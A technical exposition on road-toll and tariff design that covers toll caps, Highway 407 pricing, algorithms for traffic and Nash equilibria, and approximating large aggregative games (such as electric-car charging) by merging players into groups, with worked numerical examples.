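Revenue is nearly flat around its peak, so a cap slightly below the toll the operator would choose reduces travel time with little loss of revenue. Lowering the toll from 15 to 14 costs the operator 0.33 and saves drivers 6.33 thousand minutes. Anjos and Neto found that caps also make the operator's pricing problem much easier to solve exactly.

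With several private owners, the regulator has to anticipate how they will respond to the cap and to each other. *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2018) models this in three levels. The regulator sets one cap for all roads, the owners compete on tolls beneath it, and the drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium. The drivers travel whatever the price.

Without a cap, total travel time in this model can be arbitrarily many times the minimum. Suppose two roads have travel times proportional to traffic, and one, the bad road, is a hundred times as sensitive as the other. The best split sends about one per cent of the drivers to the bad road. The owner of the good road charges so much that a third of the drivers take the bad one, and total travel time is almost twelve times the minimum. The ratio keeps growing as the bad road gets worse. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's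 bound of five sixths is consistent with this because their users can stay at home and they measure total benefit instead of travel time.

Harks and colleagues prove that stable tolls exist under any cap when travel times rise linearly with traffic. They also give a fast algorithm for finding the best cap when every road carries traffic in the untolled equilibrium. As the cap falls, more owners charge the full cap, and those already charging it continue to do so. The possible caps therefore divide into at most as many ranges as there are roads, and within each range total travel time is a quadratic function of the cap.

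With two such roads, travel time at the best cap is at most 8/7 of the minimum. In the two-road example, a cap of 10 achieves the minimum when rival owners hold the roads. The owner of the faster road charges 10 and the other charges 5, and this difference of 5 minimises travel time. Each driver's cost falls from 36.7 to 28.3.

For more general travel times, the bound rises to twice the minimum if the owners have stable tolls without a cap. If they don't, even the best cap can leave travel time arbitrarily far above the minimum. Harks and colleagues cite Correa and co-authors, who show that separate caps for each road can always achieve the minimum, for instance when each cap equals the marginal-cost toll. Harks and colleagues point out that in practice regulators are often not allowed to treat owners differently.

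The model takes the roads as given. But a company that builds a road in return for its tolls needs enough revenue to cover the cost, so a toll cap that is ideal for traffic on an existing road might have stopped anyone from building it.

A regulator could also hold tolls down by charging the operator for lost traffic. Suppose the operator in the two-road example pays m for each driver by which traffic falls short of a target. Each lost driver then costs the operator τ + m. As long as traffic stays below the target, the condition becomes f + (τ + m) f′ = 0, and the best toll falls to 15 − m/2. With m = 10 the toll is 10, and with m = 20 it is 5, the toll that minimises travel time.

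### Highway 407

Highway 407 ETR is a 108-kilometre electronic toll road across the Greater Toronto Area. Its operator publishes the next year's tolls each November, by zone, time of day and direction. 407 ETR (2025) said the 2026 tolls were meant to manage demand in busy zones and keep traffic flowing. For 2027, 407 ETR (2026) announced increases of 5 to about 24 cents per kilometre for light vehicles.

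407 International (2026), the parent company, reported revenue of 2.01 billion Canadian dollars for 2025, up 18 per cent. Average revenue per trip rose by 12 per cent, from 14.74 to 16.46 dollars, and the number of trips rose by 6 per cent. Demand must have grown for other reasons, since higher tolls do not attract drivers, so these figures alone can't give an elasticity.

Traffic in the second quarter of 2026 looks more like a response to price. 407 International (2026) reported 18 per cent more revenue on 3 per cent fewer trips than a year earlier. Revenue per trip rose by about 22 per cent, which suggests an elasticity of roughly 0.14. But in the first quarter, under the same 2026 tolls, 407 ETR (2026) recorded 7 per cent more trips than a year earlier, after extending discounts to as many as 1.8 million drivers and businesses a month.

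Demand may also have grown in the second quarter, which would hide part of the response to price. If it grew by 5 per cent, the elasticity would be about 0.35. For the elasticity to be one, demand growth unrelated to price would have to account for the entire 18 per cent rise in revenue. The company was therefore probably charging less than the toll that would maximise its revenue over a few months. One possible reason is that drivers respond more over several years, as they change jobs or move house, so a toll that raises revenue this quarter may reduce it later.

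The discounts can also raise the operator's revenue. In the example with 8 thousand drivers who value an hour at 12 euros and 2 thousand who value it at 24, the best single toll was 9.60 euros and brought in 19.2 thousand euros. If the operator could charge the first group 3.60 euros and the second 7.20, it would collect 21.6 thousand euros, and 4 thousand drivers would use the road instead of 2 thousand.

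## Computing the equilibrium at a given price

In the two-road example, one line of algebra gives the equilibrium, f = 10 − τ/3. On a regional network with tens of thousands of roads, we don't know in advance which routes will carry traffic, so we can't write down which route costs must be equal. If each road's cost depends only on its own traffic, we can find the equilibrium by minimising Beckmann's potential with ordinary optimisation methods. Other games need an iterative method that works directly with the players' costs.

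### Beckmann's potential

If road a has travel time t_a and toll τ_a, the potential, which adds up the areas under the roads' cost curves, reads

B(f) = Σ_a ∫₀^{f_a} (t_a(x) + τ_a) dx.

For the two roads this works out as

B(f) = 1.5f² − (30 − τ)f + 300.

The slope of B, 3f − 30 + τ, is the cost of the tolled road minus the cost of the free one, so the costs match where the slope is zero. Above a toll of 30 the slope is positive for every f, so B is smallest with the tolled road empty. On a whole network, shifting a little traffic from one route to another changes B by the difference between the two routes' costs, so B can be lowered whenever some driver has a cheaper route. B is also convex if no road gets faster as traffic grows, so a method that keeps lowering it cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest point.

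The game can still have a potential when drivers value time differently. Aguirre, Kleywegt and Monteiro (2026), in *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment*, recall a condition from Dafermos's 1972 work: an extra driver of one type must raise the costs of a second type by as much as an extra driver of the second type raises the costs of the first. Drivers on the same road meet this condition if everyone's cost is measured in minutes, because an extra car delays them all equally. In the earlier example with half the drivers at 12 euros an hour and half at 24, a toll of 6 euros equals 30 minutes for the first group and 15 for the second. With g and h thousand drivers from the two groups on the tolled road, the potential is 1.5(g + h)² − 30(g + h) + 300 + 30g + 15h. It is smallest at g = 0 and h = 5, so only the second group pays. Aguirre and colleagues extend the approach to any bounded distribution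 of values of time, including a continuous one, and still get a convex problem of finite size.

The condition for a potential fails for large players on realistic roads. If a haulage firm has *a* trucks on a road with total traffic f and travel time t(f), its marginal cost is t(f) + a t′(f), and an extra truck from a rival raises that by t′(f) + a t″(f). If travel time curves upwards and the firms have different numbers of trucks on the road, their effects on each other's marginal costs differ, so there is no potential.

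### Minimising the potential

If travel times rise in a straight line, B is quadratic and a general-purpose quadratic programming solver can minimise it. Anjos and Neto also derive the dual problem, which gives lower bounds on the minimum. On the two roads at a toll of 15, any guess π of at least 25 for the drivers' equilibrium cost gives the bound

10π − (π − 25)²/2 − (π − 20)²/4.

A guess of π = 29 gives a lower bound of 261.75, and a guess of f = 6 gives B = 264, so the minimum lies between those numbers. At the true cost, π = 30, the lower bound equals the minimum, 262.5.

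Large networks need a method that never lists all the routes. The Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, repeats three steps:

1. Hold travel times at their present values and find the cheapest route for each origin and destination.
2. Work out the traffic on each road if everyone took those routes.
3. Move part of the way from the present traffic towards that pattern, choosing the fraction that makes B smallest.

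At a toll of 15, with all ten thousand drivers on the tolled road, that road costs 35 and the free one 20, so the target puts all drivers on the free road. B is smallest halfway between the current flow and the target, at f = 5, and the method finishes in one step.

Frank–Wolfe takes longer if a second free road opens that is identical to the first. In equilibrium the tolled road then carries 2.5 thousand drivers and each free road 3.75 thousand. Starting again with everyone on the tolled road, Frank–Wolfe leaves 5, 3.18, 2.96 and 2.82 thousand drivers there after its first four steps. The third step moves drivers to the first free road by taking 7 per cent of the traffic off both other roads, although the second free road already had too few drivers. On a large network, steps often undo earlier progress in this way.

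The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes a variant, conjugate Frank–Wolfe, which adjusts each search direction to account for the previous one. The method solves a worked example exactly in three iterations, though the book warns that this is unusually fast.

A different remedy is to reduce the computation in each step. Step 1 needs a shortest-path calculation from every origin. Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii (2025), in *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment*, instead pick a random fraction of the origins, for example a tenth, and update only the traffic that starts there. They report that on large networks the remaining error is almost ten times smaller for the same amount of computation. The method takes more memory because it stores each origin's traffic separately, and its advantage shrinks on small networks.

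### When there is no potential

The simplest method, letting everyone switch to the cheapest option at current costs, can fail even on two roads. At a toll of 15, ten thousand drivers on the tolled road would all move to the free one, which would then cost 40 against 25 for the tolled road, so they would all move back.

The projection iteration uses small steps instead. With c(x) the cost vector at choices x, it computes

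x_new = P(x − γ c(x)),

where γ is the step size and P returns the nearest feasible point. Each player reduces the options that cost most, and the projection then restores whatever has to hold, such as the total number of trips. A point is an equilibrium exactly when the iteration leaves it unchanged.

For the two roads, the iteration in terms of f alone is f_new = f − γ(3f − 30 + τ), cut off at 0 and 10. With a toll τ = 15 and a step γ = 0.1, f goes from 10 to 8.5, 7.45 and 6.72. Each iteration multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.7, so after twenty iterations the error is four drivers.

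Grontas, Belgioioso and colleagues (2023), in *BIG Hype*, give the general rate. Suppose costs are strongly monotone with constant α, and a change in choices never changes the cost vector by more than L times as much. If γ is below 2α/L², each iteration multiplies the error by at most

η = √(1 − γ(2α − γL²)), which is less than 1.

On the two roads, α and L are both 3. A step of 0.1 therefore gives η = 0.7, and the limit on the step is 2/3. At a step of 0.7, each iteration overshoots the equilibrium and ends farther from it than it started.

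The guarantee can be weak. If L is a hundred times α, the best step gives η = 0.99995, and reducing the error a thousandfold could take 138,000 iterations. If the game has a potential, the same method has a better guarantee, about 350 iterations. Ordinary road models may not satisfy the strong monotonicity assumption. *Certified benefit intervals for network changes under user equilibrium* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) points out that it generally fails because the standard travel-time curve is flat at zero traffic and some links in planning models have constant costs.

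When it does hold, two successive iterates are enough to bound the remaining error:

distance from x to the equilibrium ≤ |x_new − x| / (1 − η).

The first step on the two roads moves 1.5 thousand drivers, so the bound is 1.5/0.3 = 5 thousand, exactly the distance from the starting point of 10 thousand to the equilibrium. In larger games the bound usually overstates the error. Small steps alone are a poor reason to stop, because with η = 0.99995 the distance to the equilibrium could be 20,000 times the length of the last step.

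### Spreading the work over players

If each player has separate constraints, the projection splits into one small problem per player, and Grontas and colleagues let the players solve these in parallel. For an electric car that needs a fixed amount of energy, the projection shifts the charging in every available hour by the same amount, limits the result to between zero and the charger's maximum, and adjusts the shift until the total is right. If players affect each other only through total demand, each one needs to know only the totals, and the work per player doesn't grow with the number of players.

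The largest safe step shrinks as the number of firms grows, because all firms react to the same costs at once. With N equal haulage firms on the two roads, total traffic overshoots the equilibrium by more at each iteration if the step exceeds 2/(3(N + 1)), which is 0.22 for two firms and 0.0066 for a hundred. With a hundred firms and a step of 0.001, the error in total traffic falls by 30 per cent per iteration, while differences between firms fall by only 0.3 per cent. An operator who charges all firms the same toll needs only the total, and can stop long before each firm's traffic has settled.

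### Limits that players share

A road or power line may have a capacity limit that no single player controls. The usual method adds a multiplier λ, an extra cost for everyone who uses the resource. The multiplier rises while use is above the limit, falls while use is below it, and never goes below zero.

Suppose the tolled road can carry only 4 thousand drivers and the toll is 15. Each iteration then updates both numbers:

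f_new = f − 0.1(3f − 15 + λ),

λ_new = λ + 0.5(f − 4), or zero if that is negative.

The iterates settle at f = 4 and λ = 3, and each iteration multiplies the error by about 0.87 on average. If the 0.5 were replaced by a number above 3, f and λ would swing around the solution without settling.

The multiplier is also useful to the operator. If drivers bear the extra cost as a three-minute queue, the operator collects 15 × 4 = 60. Raising the toll to 18 removes the queue, keeps the same drivers and brings in 72.

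Shared limits can also create many equilibria. When the two haulage firms share the capped road at a toll of 15, each would like to send more trucks however the 4 thousand places are split. Neither gains by withdrawing any, so every split is an equilibrium. Wan and colleagues therefore use the variational Nash equilibrium, in which all players face the same multiplier for a shared limit. Here it gives each firm 2 thousand places, with λ = 7.

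*Dynamic Control of Agents playing Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (Grammatico, 2016) spreads this calculation over the players. A coordinator broadcasts a signal that combines an estimate of average behaviour with the multiplier. The players compute their best responses in parallel, and the coordinator uses only their average to update both. Players needn't reveal their costs or constraints to each other. Grammatico proves convergence from any starting point if the costs are strongly convex and the signal enters them linearly. The result is an equilibrium for players who ignore their own effect on the average, and its distance from a Nash equilibrium is at most a constant divided by the number of players.

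### Starting points and stopping rules

An operator who tries many prices can start each calculation from the equilibrium at the previous price. When the toll rises from 15 to 16, the equilibrium moves by about 333 drivers. Projection with a step size of 0.1 gets within one driver of the new equilibrium in 17 iterations if it starts from the old one, compared with 25 if it starts with every driver on the tolled road.

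The savings can be much larger on real networks. Li, Chen and Jin compared warm and cold starts on 55 changes to road capacity in the regional networks of Chicago and Philadelphia. At tight tolerances, the median warm start took 11.7 per cent as long as a cold one, although one of the 55 failed to reach the tolerance within its limits.

Their tolerance is the relative gap, which is the difference between the total cost drivers bear and the total they would bear if everyone used the cheapest routes at current costs, divided by the second total. At f = 6 and a toll of 15, these totals are 298 and 280, so the gap is 6.4 per cent. Frank–Wolfe needs almost no extra computation to find the gap, because step 1 already finds the cheapest routes.

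The same gap can allow very different errors. At a toll of 15, a relative gap of 0.0001 allows an error of about 2 drivers. At a toll of 30, where the last driver has just left the tolled road, it allows an error of 115, and the operator would record revenue of 3.5 when the true revenue is zero. The error is larger there because moving a few drivers onto an unused road with the same travel cost as the used one barely changes the gap. Li, Chen and Jin prove that, with the standard travel-time curves, a gap-based bound of the kind they study needs a relative gap of order ε² to guarantee a relative accuracy of ε in total travel cost. Guaranteeing an accuracy of one in a thousand therefore takes a gap of around one in a million.

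A search over prices doesn't need a precise equilibrium at every step. Grontas and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each trial price, so an operator can accept rougher equilibria early on. The final prices need tighter tolerances, because loose ones can reverse a comparison between two close alternatives.

### How fast current solvers are

The fastest road solvers avoid the weakness of Frank–Wolfe by shifting drivers only between particular routes whose costs differ. One of them, Algorithm B, stores for each origin the part of the network that its drivers use. Li, Chen and Jin ran it from a cold start on a desktop processor with one thread per run:

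| Network | Roads | Origin–destination pairs | Time to a relative gap of 10⁻⁶ | Time to a gap of 10⁻¹³, with guaranteed error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago regional | 39,018 | 2.30 million | 498 seconds | 4,781 seconds |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 1.15 million | 276 seconds | 2,307 seconds |

At the Chicago speed, testing a hundred toll levels would take almost 14 hours from cold starts. If warm starts saved as much time for toll changes as they did for capacity changes, the same search would take under two hours.

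*DiLLSUE* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) uses a graphics processor to compute a related equilibrium, in which drivers judge the costs of routes imperfectly. Its solver handles all destinations in one batch and doesn't list routes. On five benchmark networks, the solver's results on graphics and ordinary processors differed by less than 0.0001 per cent on average. On Sioux Falls, a test network with 24 nodes, its result was within 0.33 per cent of the Wardrop equilibrium.

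Some games take much longer to solve. The electric-car game of Wan and colleagues took hours with only 2,000 players. That was in 2018, so hardware and software may explain part of the difference. But road solvers also benefit from a potential and from shortest-path calculations that serve many drivers at once, whereas the car owners may all differ. Merging similar owners into a few groups is one way to reduce the computing time.

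## Replacing a large game with a smaller one

The electric-car game of Wan and colleagues took hours to solve because it has 48,000 unknowns. They avoid most of that work by solving a smaller game whose equilibrium is close to that of the original game. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria in Large Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (Jacquot, Wan and colleagues, 2019) presents the journal version of the method, which covers any game in which a player's cost depends on their own choice and the average choice.

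The method treats every player as too small to affect the price, then merges similar players into a few groups. Both steps introduce errors into the demand forecast. An operator who sets prices using that forecast also needs to know how much revenue the errors cost.

### Ignoring a player's own effect on the price

Like the haulage firms, a car owner has a marginal cost that includes their own effect on the price. If X is total demand in an hour, x the owner's own use and c(X) the price, it is

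c(X) + x c′(X) + marginal discomfort,

where discomfort measures how much the owner minds departing from their preferred schedule. The method drops the middle term. To do so, Wan and colleagues replace each owner with a continuum of identical tiny owners who have the same needs and preferences but cannot move the price. The solution is then a Wardrop equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

On the two roads, suppose n equal firms make the ten thousand trips. The same algebra as for the two haulage firms puts

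f = (n(30 − τ) + 20) / (3(n + 1))

thousand trips on the tolled road, whereas commuters would make 10 − τ/3. The two differ by (τ − 10)/(3(n + 1)) thousand, so the gap shrinks as the number of firms grows and widens as the toll moves away from 10.

Haurie and Marcotte's *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983) showed that the difference between the two equilibria vanishes in the limit. Each player in their congested network has one origin and one destination. As Jacquot and Wan describe the argument, the players split into smaller and smaller equal players whose combined size stays the same.

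An operator with 2,000 players can't tell from a limit how large the error is. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, give two kinds of answer. The first is that at a Wardrop equilibrium no player can gain more than 2RL₂/N by changing plan, where N is the number of players, R is the size of the largest plan any player can choose, and L₂ is the most that a player's cost can change per unit change in average use. With ten firms on the two roads and a toll of 15, a firm that left the commuters' split for its own best plan would save 1.25 seconds per trip.

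A player with nearly flat costs gains little even from a large change of plan, so a small gain doesn't prove that the two equilibria are close. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore also bound the distance between the equilibria. If costs are strongly monotone with constant α, the full lists of plans differ by at most L₂/(α√N), so average use differs by at most L₂/(αN). Doubling the number of players halves this bound on average use. Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, theirs doesn't require new players to be copies of the existing ones. Jacquot and colleagues extend the result to prices with kinks, such as block tariffs.

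When players have no strong preferences of their own, only the rise in prices with total use stabilises the game. If prices rise at a rate of at least β, the error in average use is at most √(2RL₂/(βN)), which shrinks more slowly as N grows. The bound is also loose for the two roads. If we scale up each firm's plan so that the average plan equals the traffic on the roads, then R = 10, L₂ = 20 and β = 1.5, and the bound for ten firms is 3.65 thousand trips, while the true error at a toll of 15 is 0.15 thousand.

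These results need convex choices, so they don't cover a charger that can only be on or off. *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Large Nonconvex Aggregative Games* (2022) proves that large congestion games without convexity have plans in which no player can gain more than a constant divided by n, the number of players, by changing only their own choice. A gradient-based algorithm finds such plans in at most on the order of n³ iterations.

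A finite game can also approximate an infinite one. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018), by Jacquot and Wan, uses finitely many players to approximate a continuum of users who all differ. This suits an operator whose drivers have a continuous range of values of time, since the exact equilibrium would have to list choices for infinitely many drivers.

### One equilibrium instead of several

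Dropping the own-use term also tends to leave a single equilibrium. The remaining marginal cost is the price plus the player's marginal discomfort. The price is the same for everyone and never falls as total use grows, and marginal discomfort never falls as the player's own use grows. Both parts are monotone, so their sum is too. If discomfort is strongly convex, the sum is strongly monotone and the equilibrium is unique.

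With the own-use term, this argument fails. Wan and colleagues give an example with two players and one resource, whose price is X up to a total of 4 and 3X − 8 beyond it. Suppose the players use 3 and 1, or alternatively 4 and 0. The total is 4 and the price is 4 in both cases, but the price has a kink there, so its slope can count as anything from 1 to 3. With a slope of 3 in the first case, the marginal costs are 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 and 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. With a slope of 1 in the second case, they are 8 and 4. Monotonicity requires

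(13 − 8)(3 − 4) + (7 − 4)(1 − 0) ≥ 0,

but the left side is −2. Without the own-use term, every marginal cost in the example is 4 and the left side is zero.

A game whose costs are not monotone may have several Nash equilibria. In a large game they can't be far apart, because each lies close to the same Wardrop equilibrium. An operator can therefore use one forecast per price and treat the spread among the Nash equilibria as part of the error.

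In some games the own-use term helps. Paccagnan and colleagues show that if prices rise linearly and players have no preferences of their own, the Nash conditions are strongly monotone, while the Wardrop conditions may be only monotone. The two-road example is such a game. Each firm's split of trips is unique at the Nash equilibrium, but without the own-use term only the total on each road is unique.

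### Merging similar players

Replacing 2,000 owners with 2,000 populations leaves 48,000 unknowns. To shrink the game, Jacquot and colleagues sort the populations into p groups and give each group one set of possible plans and one cost function, for example the averages over its members. Each group is weighted in proportion to its size. The equilibrium then has 2,400 unknowns with 100 groups and 120 with five.

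Two numbers measure how well the groups represent their members. The first, δ, is the largest distance between a group's set of plans and a member's set. Suppose two owners each need 10 kWh within the same two hours, and one can take at most 6 kWh an hour and the other 8. A merged owner with a limit of 7 can take 7 kWh in the first hour and 3 in the second, but the closest plan the slower charger can follow is 6 and 4. The distance between these plans is √2, or about 1.4 kWh. Some members may therefore be unable to follow the group's equilibrium plan.

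The second number, d, is the largest difference between a group's marginal cost and a member's marginal cost for the same plan. Suppose we merge drivers who value an hour at 12 euros and drivers who value it at 24 into one group at 18, with half the drivers of each type. A toll of 6 euros then equals 20 minutes for the merged driver, but 30 minutes for half the real drivers and 15 for the other half, so d is 10 minutes. At a toll of 1 euro, d is only 1.7 minutes. Groups that fit well at low prices can therefore fit badly at high ones if their members differ in how much they mind paying.

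If all members of a group are identical, δ and d are zero and merging adds no error, however many members there are.

### The combined error bound

Let X̄ be average use per player in a Nash equilibrium of the original game and X̄* the forecast from the small game. For strongly monotone costs, Jacquot and colleagues prove that

|X̄ − X̄*| ≤ L₂/(αN) + √(K/α), where K = 2R(3L₁δ/ρ + d).

L₁ is the most that a player's cost can change per unit change in their own use. The room for manoeuvre, ρ, is a distance by which all players can stay inside their own limits while respecting the limits they share. The result requires δ to be less than half of ρ.

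The number of players appears only in the term L₂/(αN), the error from ignoring players' own effect on the price. The merging error √(K/α) does not shrink as more players join, so with badly chosen groups the forecast can be as poor for two thousand owners as for two hundred.

The merging error depends on the square root of the spread within groups, so halving the error requires cutting δ and d to a quarter of their size. Differences in choice sets matter more when there is little room to adjust. If a shared limit on the power line forces some owners to charge at nearly full power all evening, a merged plan that slightly exceeds their own limits is hard to repair without breaking the shared limit.

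Stronger monotonicity shrinks both terms. An owner who strongly prefers a particular schedule stays near it even if the forecast price is slightly wrong. If only rising prices hold the equilibrium in place, the bound becomes

|X̄ − X̄*| ≤ √(2RL₂/(βN)) + √(K/β).

The bound for average use does not apply to individual plans. Errors in single plans can accumulate, and the bound on the error across the full list of plans grows with √N. This doesn't matter to an operator who sets the same prices for everyone, but the result for an owner's group is not a reliable guide to when that owner will charge.

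Choosing the groups that minimise K is hard because the problem generalises k-means clustering, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem exactly in reasonable time. Jacquot and colleagues use the standard k-means heuristic, which places each player with the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The heuristic reduces the average squared distance from members to centres, but K depends on the worst-fitting member, so one unusual owner can greatly weaken the guarantee while hardly affecting the clustering.

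### The experiment with electric cars

In the experiment, each owner needs between 1 and 30 kWh and would like to charge as soon as the car is plugged in. Random draws set each owner's charging window, hourly power limits and dislike of delay. The price in each hour follows a block tariff that starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each kWh of total demand up to 500 kWh, then by 0.2 up to 1,000 and by 0.5 beyond that. Total demand may not exceed 1,400 kWh in any hour, and demand in the last hour must be within 50 kWh of demand in the first, so that the schedule can repeat every day.

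Jacquot and colleagues describe each owner by 74 numbers and use k-means to sort the owners into 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 groups, which takes less than ten seconds. They then compute the equilibria of the full game and the small games with a projection iteration. Solving the full game took 3 hours and 26 minutes, more than six times as long as solving the game with 100 groups. Among the small games, computing time rose in proportion to the number of groups.

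The introduction of the 2018 paper gives an error below 2 per cent for the sixfold saving, but its results section reports errors between 2 and 5 per cent. The journal version repeats both figures. The range in the results section is safer to use. The error falls as the number of groups rises, so it was presumably close to 2 per cent with 100 groups.

The error falls slowly, roughly as p to the power −0.37, so halving it takes about six and a half times as many groups. Going from 100 groups to 650 might bring the error down to 1 per cent, but would lose much of the saving in time. Jacquot and colleagues explain the rate by arguing that δ and d should fall in proportion to 1/p, so that the square root in the bound gives a power of −0.5. That argument suits owners who differ in one respect, but here each owner is described by 74 numbers, and doubling the number of groups barely narrows them.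 The error falls faster than this would suggest, probably because individual errors cancel in the total.

Nearly all of the error probably comes from merging. At the average demand of about 1,290 kWh an hour, the tariff gives a price of nearly 300. An owner who takes 3 kWh in such an hour raises their own marginal cost by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 through the own-use term, which is about half a per cent of the price. A run with 2,000 separate populations would have measured this part of the error directly, but Jacquot and colleagues don't report one.

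The theoretical bound is too loose to be useful with these numbers. An owner who can take 30 kWh in two hours has a plan of size 21, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. One extra kWh of average demand is 2,000 kWh in total, which raises the top-block price by 1,000, so L₂ is about 21,000. The weakest preferences give α = 2. The term L₂/(αN) is then more than 5 kWh, while the average owner's whole daily plan has a size of only about 3.2. The bound helps identify which features of a game make the approximation good, but an operator has to measure the actual error.

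The error could be smaller or larger than in this experiment when the method is applied to other games. Jacquot and colleagues regard the experiment as close to a worst case, because they draw the owners' characteristics uniformly. Real owners are likely to fall into types, if only because chargers come in a few standard power ratings, and groups would then represent them more accurately. But the owners in the experiment need about 31,000 kWh a day in total and the hourly limits allow 33,600, so total demand has to stay near the limit in most hours whatever the owners prefer. This makes it easier to forecast than demand on a system with plenty of spare capacity.

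The reference solution may also have some error, because the iteration stops when two successive iterates differ by less than 0.001 and its steps shrink by design.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong price

Jacquot and colleagues suggest using the small game to optimise tariffs or tolls, and they leave the analysis of such a procedure as an extension. Its core is a short argument. Let R(τ) be the true revenue at price τ and F(τ) the revenue that the small game forecasts. Suppose that the forecast is wrong by at most e at every price. The operator picks the price τ_F with the highest forecast, while the best price is really τ*. Then

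R(τ_F) ≥ F(τ_F) − e ≥ F(τ*) − e ≥ R(τ*) − 2e.

The outer inequalities hold because the forecast is within e of the truth, and the middle one because τ_F has the highest forecast. The chosen price therefore loses at most 2e.

Without further assumptions, no smaller loss can be guaranteed. If two tolls would bring in 80 and 70, a forecast that is off by 5 for each can put both at 75. An operator who then picks the second toll collects 10 less than with the first.

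The same reasoning lets an operator discard prices. A price whose forecast is more than 2e below the highest forecast can't be the best one. In the example of two roads with commuters, suppose the forecast can be wrong by up to 1.5, which is 2 per cent of the highest forecast, 75. The operator then needs to solve the full game only for tolls between 12 and 18, because all other tolls have forecasts below 72.

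To find e, the operator has to convert an error in demand into an error in revenue. With posted prices, revenue is the sum of each price times total use, so its error is at most the size of the price list times the size of the error in total use. For a single toll, a 2 per cent error in traffic causes a 2 per cent error in revenue. Under a block tariff the error can be larger, because the price depends on demand. At 1,290 kWh in the car experiment, a 2 per cent error in an hour's demand changes that hour's revenue by more than 6 per cent. Part of this error cancels over the day because the owners need a fixed amount of energy, so an overestimate in one hour means an underestimate in another.

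The error bound also has to hold at every price the operator might choose. Raising an ordinary toll changes neither L₂ nor β, and it raises L₁ by no more than the toll, so one error bound covers the whole search if tolls are capped. A tariff with a steeper slope changes L₂ and β, so an operator who compares tariffs of different shapes has to check the error for each shape.

### Why the loss is usually much smaller

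Suppose the operator of the two roads faces n equal firms but models them as commuters. The forecast revenue is highest at a toll of 15, where it is 75. The true revenue is

R = τ (n(30 − τ) + 20) / (3(n + 1)),

which is highest at τ = 15 + 10/n.

| Firms | Best toll | Revenue at the best toll | Revenue at a toll of 15 | Loss from charging 15 | Forecast error at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 88.89 | 83.33 | 5.56 | 8.33 |
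| 10 | 16 | 77.58 | 77.27 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 75.251 | 75.248 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The forecast error is 25/(n + 1) and the loss is 100/(3n(n + 1)). With ten times as many firms, the error shrinks about tenfold and the loss about a hundredfold.

Charging 15 instead of 16 loses little revenue because revenue is flat at its peak, which makes the loss second-order in the pricing error. More generally, suppose the slope of true revenue falls by at least m for each unit of toll, and the forecast's slope is wrong by at most s at the chosen price. The forecast has zero slope there, so true revenue has a slope of at most s, and the loss is at most s²/(2m). With ten firms, s and m are both 0.606, and the bound equals the actual loss of 0.30.

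The guarantee of 2e is much weaker here. With ten firms, the forecast's largest error is at a toll of 30, where it predicts no revenue but the firms would pay 18.2, so 2e is 36.4. But the argument above uses only the errors at the chosen price and the best price. The forecast is too low by 2.27 at the chosen toll of 15 and by 2.91 at the best toll of 16. Because both errors have the same sign, the loss is at most their difference, 0.64. A forecast that is too low by the same amount at every price causes no loss.

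The bandwidth example of Başar and Srikant is a more extreme case. As the number of users grows, the best price and the revenue per unit of capacity both tend to 0.5. With only eight users, an operator who charged 0.5 would collect about 0.315 per unit of capacity, so the limit overstates revenue by more than half. But the best possible revenue with eight users is 0.316, so charging the limiting price loses only about half a per cent.

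### When a small error is expensive

The second-order argument requires a smooth peak, so it fails at a revenue cliff. In the example of two roads without congestion, a trip on the tolled road costs 10 + τ. Suppose half the drivers live slightly closer to the free road and need 19.9 minutes on it, while the other half need 20.1. An operator who merges them into one group with 20 minutes expects to keep everyone at a toll of 9.99 and collect 99.9. But the closer half leaves once the toll passes 9.9, so the operator collects about 50, roughly half of the 98.9 that a toll of 9.89 would have brought in.

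The 2e guarantee still holds here but is not useful, because the forecast is wrong by about 50 for every toll between 9.9 and 10. The bound on the equilibrium is not useful either. Without congestion, β is zero, so √(K/β) is infinite however similar the merged drivers are.

With congestion as in the original example, the same merging does little harm. At a toll of 15, the half of the drivers who live farther from the free road take the tolled one, and revenue is 75, as forecast. The best toll, 15.1, brings in 75.5, so the loss is 0.5, or less than 1 per cent. The loss is proportional to the difference between the drivers because revenue has a kink at 15.1.

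An operator who suspects a cliff can lower the price by slightly more than the largest difference within a group. In the example, setting the price 0.11 below the forecast cliff at 10 keeps all the drivers.

Merging players who differ greatly into one group can lose a lot of revenue, even when the roads are congested. In the example with drivers who value an hour at 12 and 24 euros, the merged model picks a toll of 4.50 euros and predicts the revenue at that toll correctly. At the true best toll of 6 euros, however, it predicts revenue of 20 thousand euros instead of 30 thousand.

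### Putting the small game inside a search

Grouping adds little computing time to a search over many prices. The 74 numbers that describe a car owner don't depend on the tariff, so the operator can form the groups once and use them for every trial price. With 100 groups, each tariff takes under 35 minutes, so a hundred tariffs would take less than two and a half days, compared with two weeks for the full game. With five groups, the search would take about three hours if time stays proportional to the number of groups, but the error would be nearer 5 per cent. An operator could use five groups for a coarse search and a hundred for a more careful one.

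The groups need to reflect whatever makes players respond differently to price. K-means treats all 74 numbers alike, so an owner's dislike of delay counts for little beside 72 hourly limits and preferences. The result also depends on the units, since measuring energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours would leave the dislike of delay with practically no influence. Before clustering, an operator who sets prices should give more weight to the characteristics that determine who leaves when a price rises.

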